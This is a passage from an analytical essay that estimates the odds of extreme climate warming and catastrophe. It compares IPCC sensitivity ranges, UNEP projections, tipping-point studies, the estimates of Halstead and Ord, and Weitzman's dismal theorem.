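Most of the spread in these odds comes from uncertainty about how the planet will respond to a given path of emissions. The main measure of that response is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of atmospheric CO2. The oceans take centuries to warm fully, so only part of that warming will have happened by 2100. TCRE, which underlies carbon budgets, instead describes warming while emissions are still accumulating.

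The IPCC's 2021 report gave a best estimate of 3°C for the warming that would eventually result from doubling CO2, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. It assigned high confidence to the lower end of the very likely range but only medium confidence to the upper end. If that range covers 90 percent of the probability and the remaining 10 percent splits evenly, the chance of more than 5°C is about one in 20.

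The upper end is hard to rule out because of the way feedbacks add up. If nothing else changed, doubling CO2 would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker surfaces that absorb sunlight. Clouds change as well. If these feedbacks together return a fraction *f* of any warming as further warming, the total is

sensitivity = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − *f*).

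The sensitivity is 2.4°C when *f* is 0.5, 3°C at 0.6, 4°C at 0.7 and 6°C at 0.8. If the estimate of *f* is 0.6, an error of 0.1 therefore matters much more when the true value is higher than when it is lower. To exclude 6°C, scientists have to show that *f* is well below 0.8, which is difficult because the response of clouds to warming is the least certain of the feedbacks.

The temperature record doesn't settle how sensitive the climate is to greenhouse gases either. The world has warmed by about 1.24°C, but aerosols have offset an uncertain share of the warming from greenhouse gases. The larger that share, the more sensitive the climate must be to have warmed this much. The patterns of sea surface warming in recent decades may also have produced more cooling from clouds than future patterns will.

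Studies from 2025 have mostly challenged the lower half of the range. In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint for low climate sensitivity models* (2025), Gunnar Myhre and colleagues compared climate models with satellite measurements of how much more heat the Earth absorbs than it gives off. This imbalance has grown quickly since 2001, and models with low sensitivity generally failed to reproduce this. James Hansen and colleagues went much further in *Global Warming Has Accelerated* (2025), arguing that aerosols had hidden more warming than the IPCC assumed and that the sensitivity is about 4.5°C.

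Myhre and colleagues' result would raise the odds of severe warming somewhat by making the mildest outcomes less plausible, but it provides little information about values above 5°C. Hansen's sensitivity estimate of 4.5°C would matter more. It lies at about the 90th percentile of the IPCC's distribution, so if it were correct, warming in 2100 under current policies would probably be nearer 3.3°C than 2.6°C. Many climate scientists dispute his estimate, and evidence from past climates and observed cloud changes supports the IPCC's lower central value. The IPCC will not publish a new assessment of sensitivity until later this decade.

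### The 10 percent chance of 6°C

People who use climate as a benchmark for catastrophic risk sometimes cite a much more alarming estimate from *Climate Shock* (2015), by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. The book put the chance of eventually passing 6°C at about 10 percent, even if governments kept their existing promises. The estimate was reasonable then, but its main inputs are out of date.

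Wagner and Weitzman started from an IEA projection that greenhouse gases would reach the equivalent of 700 parts per million of CO2 by 2100, compared with 280 before industrialisation. Each doubling adds the same amount of warming, so

eventual warming = sensitivity × log₂(700 ÷ 280) = sensitivity × 1.32.

They combined this with the IPCC's 2013 range for sensitivity, which was 1.5 to 4.5°C with no best estimate, and extended the range upwards with a lognormal curve. The curve's median is 2.6°C, which gives a median warming of 3.4°C. Warming passes 6°C only if sensitivity is above 4.5°C. The IPCC's terms "likely" and "very likely" begin at 66 and 90 percent. If the IPCC's range has a 78 percent chance of containing the true value, halfway between those two thresholds, the chance of passing 6°C is 11 percent, which matches their published result.

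The calculation can be repeated with newer inputs. Hausfather finds that current policies most closely match, or fall slightly below, a middle-of-the-road IPCC scenario in which greenhouse gases and other influences trap an extra 4.5 watts per square metre by 2100, which corresponds to roughly 620 parts per million. A lognormal curve for climate sensitivity with a median of 3°C and a 5 percent chance of exceeding 5°C fits the upper half of the IPCC's 2021 range.

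| Greenhouse gases in 2100 (CO2 equivalent) | Sensitivity range | Median eventual warming | Chance of passing 6°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 parts per million | IPCC 2013 | 3.4°C | 11% |
| 700 parts per million | IPCC 2021 | 4.0°C | 9% |
| 620 parts per million | IPCC 2013 | 3.0°C | 6% |
| 620 parts per million | IPCC 2021 | 3.4°C | 4% |

Lower emissions account for between two thirds and four fifths of the fall from 11 to 4 percent, depending on which input changes first, and the new sensitivity range accounts for the rest. The IPCC narrowed the range considerably, but its best estimate of 3°C is higher than the 2.6°C in the middle of Wagner and Weitzman's curve. The higher estimate offsets much of the reduction in risk from the narrower range.

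Emissions projections have fallen for reasons that researchers still debate. Hausfather recalls that fifteen years ago many of them implied 4 or 5°C of warming by 2100. Shortly before the Paris Agreement, the IEA and Climate Action Tracker projected about 3.5°C, though UNEP's retrospective estimate for policies at the time of the agreement is just below 4°C. Since then, renewable energy has become much cheaper and emissions growth has slowed, from an average of 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 percent since 2016, according to Carbon Brief. But some of the old projections assumed an implausible expansion of coal. One high-emissions scenario that many people treated as business as usual was designed to represent the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. Hausfather thinks it is largely unknowable how much of the fall reflects real progress and how much reflects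 unrealistic starting points.

The 4 percent in the last row is the chance of eventually reaching 6°C if greenhouse gases stay at their 2100 level for the centuries the oceans take to finish warming, not the chance of 6°C in 2100. A curve fitted to UNEP's published points for this century gives 6°C a chance of only a few in a million, but 6°C lies so far beyond those points that a model of this kind can't reliably estimate such a small probability. Much of the apparent contrast between Wagner and Weitzman's 10 percent and today's negligible odds therefore comes from comparing eventual warming with warming by 2100.

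The 4 percent estimate is also sensitive to the shape of the curve above 5°C, where the IPCC gives no probabilities, and to greenhouse gas levels, which may well change after 2100. If countries reached net-zero emissions, the oceans and forests would gradually remove some CO2 from the air, and the planet would never reach the full warming in the table.

### What the projections leave out

UNEP's odds reflect uncertainty about how the climate would respond to one projected path of emissions. They leave out most of the uncertainty about the path itself, and the emulators represent some physical processes only roughly.

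Policies may weaken. Hausfather describes a possible world of regional conflict and isolationism in which governments subsidise domestic fossil fuels and repeal existing climate laws. Climate Action Tracker says the United States, Canada and New Zealand are already rolling back climate action, and UNEP's 2025 projection for American emissions in 2030 was a billion tonnes higher than its 2024 projection, mainly because of policy reversals. In the IEA's two scenarios, warming reaches 2.5°C if policy expands modestly and 2.9°C if governments abandon their plans and keep only what is already law.

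A change of a few tenths of a degree in the median makes a large difference to the chance of extreme warming. The next table shows the results of moving UNEP's fitted curve up or down to match other central estimates, without changing its shape.

| Median warming in 2100 | Chance of passing 3°C | Chance of passing 4°C |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C (IEA, modest expansion) | 16% | 0.5% |
| 2.6°C (UNEP) | 21% | 0.8% |
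| 2.7°C (Climate Action Tracker) | 28% | 1.5% |
| 2.9°C (IEA, existing law only) | 43% | 4% |

Between the first and last rows, the chance of passing 3°C nearly triples and the chance of passing 4°C rises about eightfold. If we treat the spread of central estimates in Hausfather's review as uncertainty about emissions and combine it with the uncertainty about the climate, the chance of passing 4°C is about 2 percent, double the figure for UNEP's single path.

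Policies may also strengthen, which would lower the chance of extreme warming. Hausfather thinks that emissions below the current-policy path are considerably more likely than policies staying frozen for the rest of the century, because governments have strengthened their policies over the past two decades and clean technology has advanced faster than expected. However, Climate Action Tracker finds that overall climate action has stalled for five consecutive years, though it also thinks emissions could be about to peak.

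Many climate scientists expect more warming than the models project. Hausfather cites a 2024 survey in which 58 percent of the IPCC authors who responded saw at least an even chance of reaching 3°C by 2100. A year later, UNEP put the chance at 20 percent. The survey asked about warming in general, so respondents may have expected governments to weaken their climate policies, the climate to respond more strongly than the models project, or both. Climate scientists have no special expertise in forecasting politics, but the gap is large enough to count against treating 20 percent as an upper limit.

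Carbon-cycle feedbacks mostly raise the chance of extreme warming. Land and oceans now absorb about half of the CO2 that people emit, but they are likely to absorb a smaller share as they warm, while thawing permafrost and burning forests release more carbon. The emulators include the weakening of these sinks, but they represent permafrost, wetlands and fires crudely or not at all. Hausfather notes that, at the high end of published estimates, feedbacks could raise the CO2 concentrations in a scenario designed for 4.5 watts per square metre to those of one designed for 6 watts. In the IPCC's 2013 projections, the second scenario was about 0.4°C warmer by the end of the century. If feedbacks added 0.4°C to what the emulators already include, median warming under current policies would rise to 3.0°C and the chance of passing 4°C to between 5 and 6 percent. Because the 0.4°C comes from the high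 end of the estimates, this possibility raises the overall odds by much less.

Feedbacks of this kind grow over time. Christine Kaufhold and colleagues, in *Interplay between climate and carbon cycle feedbacks could substantially enhance future warming* (2025), simulated the next thousand years with a model that includes CO2 and methane released by natural systems. They found that even with low or moderate emissions, warming could end up well above the usual estimates, particularly if climate sensitivity is high. A planet that warms more also releases more carbon, so high sensitivity and strong feedbacks tend to occur together. An emulator that treats them as unrelated will therefore understate the chance of extreme warming.

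Most projections also stop at 2100, but warming under current policies continues after that. Climate Action Tracker's projection and the IEA's higher scenario are both still rising in 2100. UNEP estimates that five years of CO2 emissions at today's rate raise peak warming by about 0.1°C. Emissions at half that rate after 2100 would add roughly another 1°C over the following century. A run that reached 3.3°C in 2100 would then pass 4°C some decades later, and the chance of ever passing 4°C would be closer to one in ten than to one in 100. If emissions reached net zero soon after 2100, warming would roughly stop, give or take the few tenths of a degree in the zero emissions commitment.

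## Turning degrees of warming into odds of catastrophe

Under current policies, the world has about a 20 percent chance of passing 3°C of warming this century. Calculating the chance of catastrophe from that figure also requires the probability that warming above 3°C would lead to catastrophe. Two well-known estimates of the overall risk differ by a factor of 100, and most of that difference comes from this second probability.

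To combine the two, analysts can divide warming into bands and add up the results:

chance of catastrophe = sum over all bands of (chance of the band × chance of catastrophe in that band)

UNEP's odds, with the extrapolated 1 percent for 4°C, supply the first factor.

| Warming this century | Chance under current policies | Chance of catastrophe in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 8% | ? |
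| 2–3°C | 72% | ? |
| 3–4°C | 19% | ? |
| Above 4°C | 1% | ? |

Climate scientists can check the middle column, at least roughly, against 150 years of measurements. Nobody can check the last column this way, because no industrial civilisation has lived through 3°C of warming.

The odds also depend on what counts as a catastrophe. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, within years or decades. It defines "global decimation" as a loss of 10 percent. Today those thresholds are about two billion and 800 million deaths. Many other writers use "catastrophic" or "existential" without defining them. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) complain in *The existential risk space of climate change* that scientists have framed, defined and analysed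 existential climate risk poorly.

The formula also counts catastrophes that would have happened anyway. Isolating warming's contribution requires subtracting the chance of catastrophe in a world without warming. Suppose, for illustration, that a nuclear war that kills a quarter of humanity has a 2 percent chance this century without warming and a 2.2 percent chance in a world above 3°C. Warming then adds 0.2 percentage points in the fifth of cases where it exceeds 3°C, or a chance of one in 2,500 overall. This increase could add more to the risk of catastrophe than the direct effects of heat, even though nobody can measure such a small change in the odds of nuclear war.

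### Tipping points and the Atlantic circulation

A tipping point is a level of warming beyond which change in part of the climate system sustains itself. Estimates of these levels have tended to fall. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* (Kemp 2023) cites an assessment of 16 vulnerable parts of the system, which found that six would probably tip between 1.5 and 2°C, including tropical coral reefs and the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, by some 160 scientists led by Tim Lenton of the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs were already passing their tipping point, at about 1.2°C.

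Many of these changes are slow. In *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a book-length report on climate change as a threat to humanity's long-term future, Halstead (2022) expects the sea to rise about 75 centimetres this century under current policies and ten metres over 10,000 years. The dangerous exception is a fast collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which he thinks would raise the sea by around five metres in a century and flood many large cities, especially in Asia.

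The Atlantic overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm water north, and its collapse could do harm much sooner. A collapse would cool and dry the lands around the North Atlantic and probably weaken the monsoons that water crops in India and West Africa. The 2025 tipping points report warned that this could happen below 2°C of warming. Halstead cites model estimates of a 1 to 5 percent chance of collapse at 4°C, though he thinks they are probably too low.

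Two studies from 2025 reached different results on whether warming could shut down the Atlantic overturning circulation. Jonathan Baker and colleagues ran 34 climate models under extreme conditions, including a sudden quadrupling of CO2. The circulation weakened in every model but never collapsed completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continue well past 2100. The deep northern part of the circulation eventually shut down in 70 percent of runs with high emissions, 37 percent with intermediate emissions and 25 percent with low emissions. The results are partly compatible, because a weak circulation can survive after the deep northern flow has stopped. But the second study suggests that projections ending in 2100 miss much of the risk.

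Neither study estimates deaths. A failed monsoon could cause a famine among hundreds of millions of people, or governments could cover most of the shortfall with grain reserves and imports. Even if we knew exactly where the tipping point was, the last column of the table would remain largely blank.

The most extreme possibility is the loss of the low clouds that shade subtropical oceans. In one simple model, these clouds break up once CO2 reaches about 1,200 parts per million, which adds roughly 8°C to the warming that has occurred by then. Kemp and colleagues say the world could approach such concentrations by the end of the century. Halstead thinks hundreds of millions of people might die if the world reached them, but he finds it hard to construct a plausible scenario in which it does. He has the better case on this point, because current policies lead to about 620 parts per million in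 2100, even counting the other greenhouse gases as CO2.

### Deaths from heat and hunger

According to the Lancet Countdown, an annual review of climate and health, heat killed about 546,000 people a year between 2012 and 2021. Heat would have killed some of them even without climate change, and cold still kills several times as many.

Tamma Carleton and colleagues (2022) compared death rates and temperatures across regions of 40 countries, then projected the relationship forward, allowing for adaptation. Under very high emissions, they estimated about 73 extra deaths per 100,000 people in 2100, or about seven million a year in a population of ten billion. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* puts five million a year near the top of the range and considers even that too high.

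Marco Springmann and colleagues (2016) estimated deaths from hunger and poor diets by linking a model of crops and trade to a model of diet and disease. They projected 529,000 climate-related deaths in 2050 under high emissions, mostly from eating less fruit and fewer vegetables rather than from starvation. They still projected that food supplies would improve over time, but by less than they would without warming.

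These losses are enormous but fall far short of either threshold for catastrophe. At seven million deaths a year, the toll would take well over a century to reach a tenth of humanity. A global catastrophe would need something these studies leave out, such as simultaneous harvest failures that lead to export bans, state collapse or war.

There is some evidence for the first step. Kemp and colleagues cite a study in which the chance that the four leading maize regions all lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year rises from 7 percent at 2°C to 86 percent at 4°C. Halstead accepts that simultaneous losses will become more common, but he expects yields to be much higher by then, so that total food production at 4°C would very probably still exceed today's. The two claims are consistent, because a world with plenty of food on average can still have terrible years. Whether a bad year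 becomes a famine depends heavily on trade and on how governments respond.

Estimates of exposure to deadly heat measure how many people need protection, and the death toll depends on how many get it. Kemp and colleagues cite the IPCC's finding that 50 to 75 percent of humanity could face life-threatening heat and humidity by the end of the century. Camilo Mora and colleagues estimated in 2017 that about 30 percent of people already lived where conditions passed a deadly threshold on at least 20 days a year. Most of those people survive every summer, so the IPCC's range is not a forecast of deaths.

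### Economic damage and a retracted estimate

Economists estimate how much smaller the world economy would be with warming than without it. Some add up damage to areas such as farming, health and buildings. Others look for a statistical relationship between past temperatures and economic output, then extend it to higher temperatures. The second method usually produces larger estimates of losses.

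Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016), in *The risk of climate ruin*, report that in three leading models of the older kind, 4°C of warming reduces world output by only 1 to 5 percent. They give these models little weight because the models' results at high temperatures follow from assumptions that no data can constrain. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, cite losses of about 2 to 15 percent from the warming in a middle-of-the-road scenario.

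The most prominent recent estimate comes from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024 and retracted in December 2025. They used four decades of output data from more than 1,600 regions and concluded that past emissions and inertia had already committed the world to a 19 percent loss of income by mid-century, and that high emissions would raise the loss to about 62 percent by 2100. Before the retraction, other economists found that faulty data from Uzbekistan accounted for much of the result. Without Uzbekistan, the estimated loss for 2100 fell to 23 percent.

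| Estimate | Warming or scenario | Loss of world output |
|---|---|---|
| Three older models, cited by Bettis and colleagues | 4°C | 1–5% |
| Studies that add up sectors, cited by Halstead | 4°C | About 5% |
| Range cited by Burgess and colleagues | 2.1–3.5°C | 2–15% |
| Statistical studies, cited by Halstead | 4°C | About 25% |
| Kotz and colleagues, retracted | High emissions, 2100 | 62% |
| The same without Uzbekistan | High emissions, 2100 | 23% |

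If incomes would triple by 2100 without warming, a 25 percent loss leaves people on average 2.25 times as rich as today. Even the retracted estimate of a 62 percent loss would leave them slightly richer. This is the best argument that plausible warming does not by itself destroy civilisation. It applies much less to people in poor tropical countries, and Halstead thinks climate change may leave a significant fraction of those countries worse off than today. Studies that add up losses sector by sector also omit tipping points and war, so a low estimate cannot show that either is unlikely to cause a collapse.

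### Whether researchers neglect the worst cases

Kemp and colleagues argue in *Climate Endgame* that scientists have studied the worst outcomes too little to rule them out. They cite a review of 2,143 papers on climate and health, only 189 of which discussed extreme impacts or systemic risks such as famine and conflict. In his later chapter, Kemp adds that fewer than 10 percent of the temperatures mentioned in IPCC reports are 3°C or higher, although more than 60 percent of IPCC authors who answered a survey expected at least 3°C of warming. He and his colleagues blame the Paris targets, which drew research towards 1.5 and 2°C, and a scientific culture of avoiding drama for this neglect.

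They also describe how warming might contribute to a catastrophe without causing it alone. It could provoke conflict, spread disease, or strain so many systems that they fail together. It could also leave survivors of another disaster unable to recover. Kemp gives an example in which people cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a nuclear war ends the spraying, and the survivors face 4.5°C of warming within decades.

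Burgess and colleagues agree that researchers should study such scenarios but deny that the field neglects them. They found that two extreme emissions scenarios, now widely considered implausible, account for about half of all scenario mentions in recent IPCC reports on impacts. Both counts can be right, because a paper may use an extreme scenario to study crops in 2050 without asking what happens to a society at 4°C. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, fear that the proposed research could spread hopelessness. That is a reason to communicate the research carefully, but it doesn't change the odds.

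Some numbers in *Climate Endgame* overstate the danger. It projects that two billion people will live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared with 30 million today, but this assumes rapid population growth, heavy coal use and no climate policy. It also gives an 18 percent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. A curve fitted to the IPCC's range puts that chance at only about 10 percent, and gives 18 percent for exceeding 4°C.

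In *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp, Xu and colleagues concede that the highest emissions now look unlikely, but argue that disaster can arise at lower warming, in any of five layers: emissions, the climate's response, impacts, the fragility of societies and human reactions. If each layer has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, they write, the chance of catastrophe across all five is still about 5 percent (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049).

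The 5 percent is an illustration that depends entirely on the assumed 99 percent. With 99.9 percent per layer, it would be 0.5 percent. The calculation also assumes that a failure in any single layer is enough to cause a catastrophe, but high emissions alone kill few people if the climate responds weakly and societies cope. If a catastrophe required all five layers to fail, each with an independent chance of one in ten, the total would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. The layers also influence one another, as Kemp and colleagues point out, and a famine in a fragile state is more likely to end in war. Such links raise the chance that all five layers fail but lower the chance that at least one does, because failures coincide more often. The right answer probably lies somewhere in the very wide range between these two calculations.

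### When a temperature gets the label "catastrophic"

Another approach is to pick a temperature and treat everything above it as catastrophe. In 2017 the climate scientists Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan proposed classifying warming above 1.5°C as "dangerous", above 3°C as "catastrophic" and above 5°C as "unknown??", a class in which they saw possible existential threats. Monroe's *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential "Existential" Threats*, written for their university, reported that the question marks acknowledged that the last class was subjective. By this classification, UNEP's odds mean a 20 percent chance of "catastrophic" climate change, which is not the same as a 20 percent chance that a quarter of humanity dies.

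Xu and Ramanathan highlighted outcomes with a 5 percent chance. Ramanathan compared these odds to boarding a plane with a one in 20 chance of crashing, and said that we would refuse to board but were willing to send our children and grandchildren. The comparison works only if passing the chosen temperature is like a crash, which nobody has established. Ramanathan's point that later generations bear the risk is still fair.

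Their warming odds are also out of date. *Well below 2ºC* (2017), a summary of their work by the advocacy group IGSD, gives three scenarios without climate policy. Median warming in 2100 ranges from 4.1 to 5.8°C across the three, and the level with a 5 percent chance of being exceeded ranges from 5.9 to 7.7°C. The median under current policies is now about 2.6°C. Their scenario with strong action had only a 5 percent chance of exceeding 2.2°C.

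Scientific American's *The Window Is Closing to Avoid Dangerous Global Warming* made the odds sound worse still, reporting a one in 20 chance that the 2.2 trillion tonnes of CO2 already in the air could bring an existential threat, meaning more than 5°C of warming by 2100. But the strong-action scenario limits total CO2 emissions to the same 2.2 trillion tonnes. Its cuts to methane and soot avoid about 1.2°C, which is far too little to explain the gap between 2.2°C and 5°C.

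Bettis and colleagues set their threshold for "climate ruin" at 4°C, where the IPCC rated all five of its main reasons for concern as high. They took their standard for acceptable risk from insurance. British and European regulators require insurers to hold enough capital to keep the chance of ruin below 0.5 percent a year, which compounds to about 40 percent over a century. For insurers with an AA credit rating, the chance is about 0.02 percent a year, or 2 percent over a century. Using older estimates, in which past emissions alone might carry as much as a 27 percent chance of 4°C, they concluded that the world was taking more risk with the climate than insurers take with their solvency.

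Newer estimates of the odds make the conclusion less clear. The chance of passing 4°C this century is about 1 or 2 percent, no higher than an AA-rated insurer's risk of ruin. But Bettis and colleagues wanted to limit peak warming at any date, and the chance of eventually passing 4°C could approach one in ten if emissions continue after 2100. Their comparison also treats 4°C as certain ruin, although the older economic models they criticise show a loss of only a few percent at that temperature.

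### Halstead's and Ord's estimates

Halstead's best guess is that the risk of existential catastrophe from climate change is about one in 100,000, and he finds it hard to reach an estimate above one in 1,000. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the risk at about one in 1,000 over the next hundred years.

Halstead's figure covers indirect effects, chiefly war between great powers. He expects warming to influence war by damaging farms, which could cause civil conflict that draws in other countries. He thinks this could matter for the risk of war between India and Pakistan or India and China, but finds it hard to see climate change driving a war between the United States and either Russia or China. He modeled these steps but warned that almost no research exists on many of them.

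He assessed direct extinction separately and, using several models, could not get a risk above one in 100,000 over all time. A runaway greenhouse effect would need at least 3,000 parts per million of CO2, more than recoverable fossil fuels could produce. The Earth has also been some 17°C hotter without losing all life, and he finds no link between hot periods and ecological disaster since the start of the Cretaceous, 145 million years ago. Kemp, by contrast, stresses that climate change played a part in each of the five mass extinctions, and that today's warming is about ten times faster than the warming in the worst of them. The geological evidence is a poor guide to human deaths either way, because these events happened before there were farms, air conditioning or nuclear weapons.

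Readers who commented on Halstead's summary raised narrower objections. One noted that he put permafrost carbon at about a trillion tonnes, while his source gives 1.7 to 2 trillion once deeper layers are included. Another observed that hardly anyone had engaged with the technical argument and proposed paying someone to spend one to three months looking for errors. Nineteen experts reviewed the report before publication, but its central estimate depends on one person's judgement about war.

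Kemp's criticism of Ord is more fundamental. Ord defines an existential catastrophe by the loss of humanity's potential, but leaves humanity to work out what that potential is during a long future period of reflection. Kemp also argues that Ord mostly considers whether warming would make the whole Earth uninhabitable, rather than whether it could lead to extinction through war and collapse. He calls Ord's precise figure largely baseless, because even the best forecasters do poorly on geopolitical questions more than a year ahead.

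Ord describes his estimates as orders of magnitude that could easily be wrong by a factor of three. Kemp himself says that nobody knows whether climate change could spiral into extinction. That is defensible, but anyone who has to compare risks must still act as if some range were right, and Kemp's objections apply to both low and high ranges. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, takes the middle position that the narrower range for climate sensitivity has made the worst scenarios less likely, but that researchers have not yet ruled out some of the extremes.

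### A worked example

The conversion formula also runs backwards. Suppose that all the existential risk lies above 3°C, and that the chance of passing 3°C is 20 percent. Dividing each overall estimate by 0.2 gives the chance of existential catastrophe in a world that passes 3°C:

- for Halstead, 0.00001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000
- for Ord, 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005, or one in 200.

Someone who thinks one in 200 is too low for a world above 3°C would have to put the overall risk higher than Ord does. For climate change to carry a 10 percent risk of existential catastrophe, as some researchers estimate for AI, half of all worlds above 3°C would need to end in such a catastrophe.

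The example is too simple because it assumes no risk below 3°C, where 80 percent of the probability lies, and treats 3.1°C and 5°C as equally dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe instead rises tenfold from each band to the next, the same overall estimates imply the following.

| Warming this century | Chance in this band, from Halstead's total | Chance in this band, from Ord's total | Share of the total risk |
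|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 36,000 | Under 1% |
| 2–3°C | 1 in 360,000 | 1 in 3,600 | 20% |
| 3–4°C | 1 in 36,000 | 1 in 360 | 52% |
| Above 4°C | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 36 | 28% |

A fifth of the risk now comes from warming of 2 to 3°C, which is much less likely to cause catastrophe than higher warming but far more likely to happen. The tenfold steps are invented, and steeper steps would put more of the risk above 4°C.

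Both versions also combine UNEP's recent odds with older estimates. Halstead assumed about a 5 percent chance of 4°C, several times the current figure. If he kept his view of how dangerous each temperature is, his total should now be lower. Ord's estimate covers a hundred years, while Halstead gives no period for his figure for indirect risk, and much of the warming could come after 2100. Adjusting for these differences might change the results severalfold, which is small compared with the hundredfold gap between the two estimates.

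### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Weitzman, who co-wrote *Climate Shock*, argued that extreme outcomes can matter more than all the others, however improbable they are. He made this argument with his "dismal theorem" in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

The first is risk aversion. Economists usually assume that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. A standard formula values an extra unit at *c*^(−η), where *c* is future consumption as a share of today's and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2 and consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is today. As consumption approaches zero, the value grows without limit.

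The second is a fat tail, which means that the probability of outcomes shrinks slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman showed how limited data produce one. Extreme outcomes are very rare under a bell curve whose spread is known exactly. But scientists have to estimate the spread from a finite number of observations, and it might be larger than they think. Averaging over all the possible spreads gives a curve with much fatter tails. More data make the tails thinner, but never as thin as those of a bell curve.

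The expected value of an extra unit is the average of its values across all outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome. The invented numbers below compare a thin tail with a fat one, for η = 2.

| Consumption | Value of an extra unit | Thin tail: probability | Contribution | Fat tail: probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
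| 1/100 | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

With the thin tail, the contributions shrink and the sum converges to about 0.11. With the fat tail, each row adds ten times as much as the one before, so the sum grows without limit. In Weitzman's version, the fall in consumption is on a logarithmic scale, *z* = −ln *c*. The value of an extra unit of consumption then grows like *e*^(η*z*), while the probability shrinks only like a power of *z*. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the sum is again infinite. Taken literally, this result means society should give up almost anything today to secure a little more consumption in the worst futures.

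Weitzman did not take the infinite sum literally. He set a minimum level of consumption, which makes the sum finite, and showed that the sum grows without limit as that minimum falls. In the table, the sum is about 11 after three rows and would be about 111 after a fourth. The result depends on where the economist stops, and there is little in the data to guide that choice.

William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. One is that the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay nearly everything to remove an arbitrarily small chance of ruin, but people accept small risks of death when they drive or fly. The same reasoning would justify unlimited spending against asteroids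 and every other remote threat, leaving no way to choose between them. Nordhaus added that a fat tail for temperature need not produce one for consumption, because governments can learn and respond over the decades that warming takes. In his own model of the climate and the economy, catastrophe required a combination of high climate sensitivity, steep damages and a failure to act.

These objections refute the infinite result, but Nordhaus accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters a great deal. An analysis that assumes a thin-tailed distribution can make severe climate risk look negligible because of that assumption alone. This supports Kemp and colleagues' advice to treat climate policy as insurance against the worst outcomes instead of relying on the average damage in economic models.

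The theorem is not evidence that catastrophe is likely, though. In the fat-tailed example, the sum is infinite, so a tiny chance of catastrophe can dominate the decision, but the chance of losing at least nine tenths of consumption is only about one in 900.

### What a one in three chance of missing 2°C implies

Scientists agree that dangerous climate thresholds exist, but they are highly uncertain where those thresholds are and have never identified 2°C as one of them, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). A world that misses the 2°C target by a tenth of a degree is therefore only slightly more dangerous than one that just meets it.

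A typical IPCC pathway with a better than two in three chance of staying below 2°C has about a 1 percent chance of passing 3°C. If all the existential risk lies above 3°C, the overall risk is one in 20,000 using Ord's one in 200, and one in two million using Halstead's one in 20,000. If we instead use the tenfold steps between bands, the figures are about one in 9,000 and one in 900,000. All four are thousands of times smaller than one in three. The chance of a global catastrophe short of an existential one must be higher, but none of the sources here has a comparable estimate.

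The ordinary harm of warming is large compared with the expected deaths from an existential catastrophe. If such a catastrophe killed all 8.2 billion people alive today, Halstead's one in 100,000 would amount to 82,000 expected deaths. Springmann and colleagues found that strong climate policy would prevent 29 to 71 percent of the diet-related deaths they projected, leaving at least 150,000 in 2050 alone. Ord's estimate amounts to about eight million expected deaths, roughly the total from diet-related deaths over several decades, before counting heat, floods or disease. Halstead and Ord also worry about extinction because it would prevent every later generation from existing.

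## Who chose the odds, and whether anyone accepted them

Governments chose the 2°C limit, but no climate treaty sets a required probability of staying below it. Scientists and modellers supplied the odds of 50 and 67 percent because they needed a probability to convert the limit into tonnes of CO2. Governments have never accepted a one in three chance of failure in an international agreement. The nearest thing to an official tolerance for extreme warming is a British rule from 2008, which aimed to keep the chance of 4°C below 1 percent.

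### Limits without odds

The European Union's environment ministers adopted 2°C as a limit on global warming in 1996. World leaders brought the limit into the global climate negotiations with the *Copenhagen Accord* (2009). These negotiations take place under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a treaty that nearly every country has joined. The accord cites a "scientific view" that the temperature increase "should be below 2 degrees Celsius", and it contains no probability. The full conference took note of the accord but did not adopt it.

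Countries formally adopted the limit a year later in Cancún. One paragraph of the UNFCCC decision calls greenhouse gases the "very likely" cause of most warming since the mid-twentieth century, which in IPCC terms means a chance of at least 90 percent. The next paragraph sets the goal of holding warming below 2°C but gives no odds of meeting it, even though the negotiators had the vocabulary of probability in front of them.

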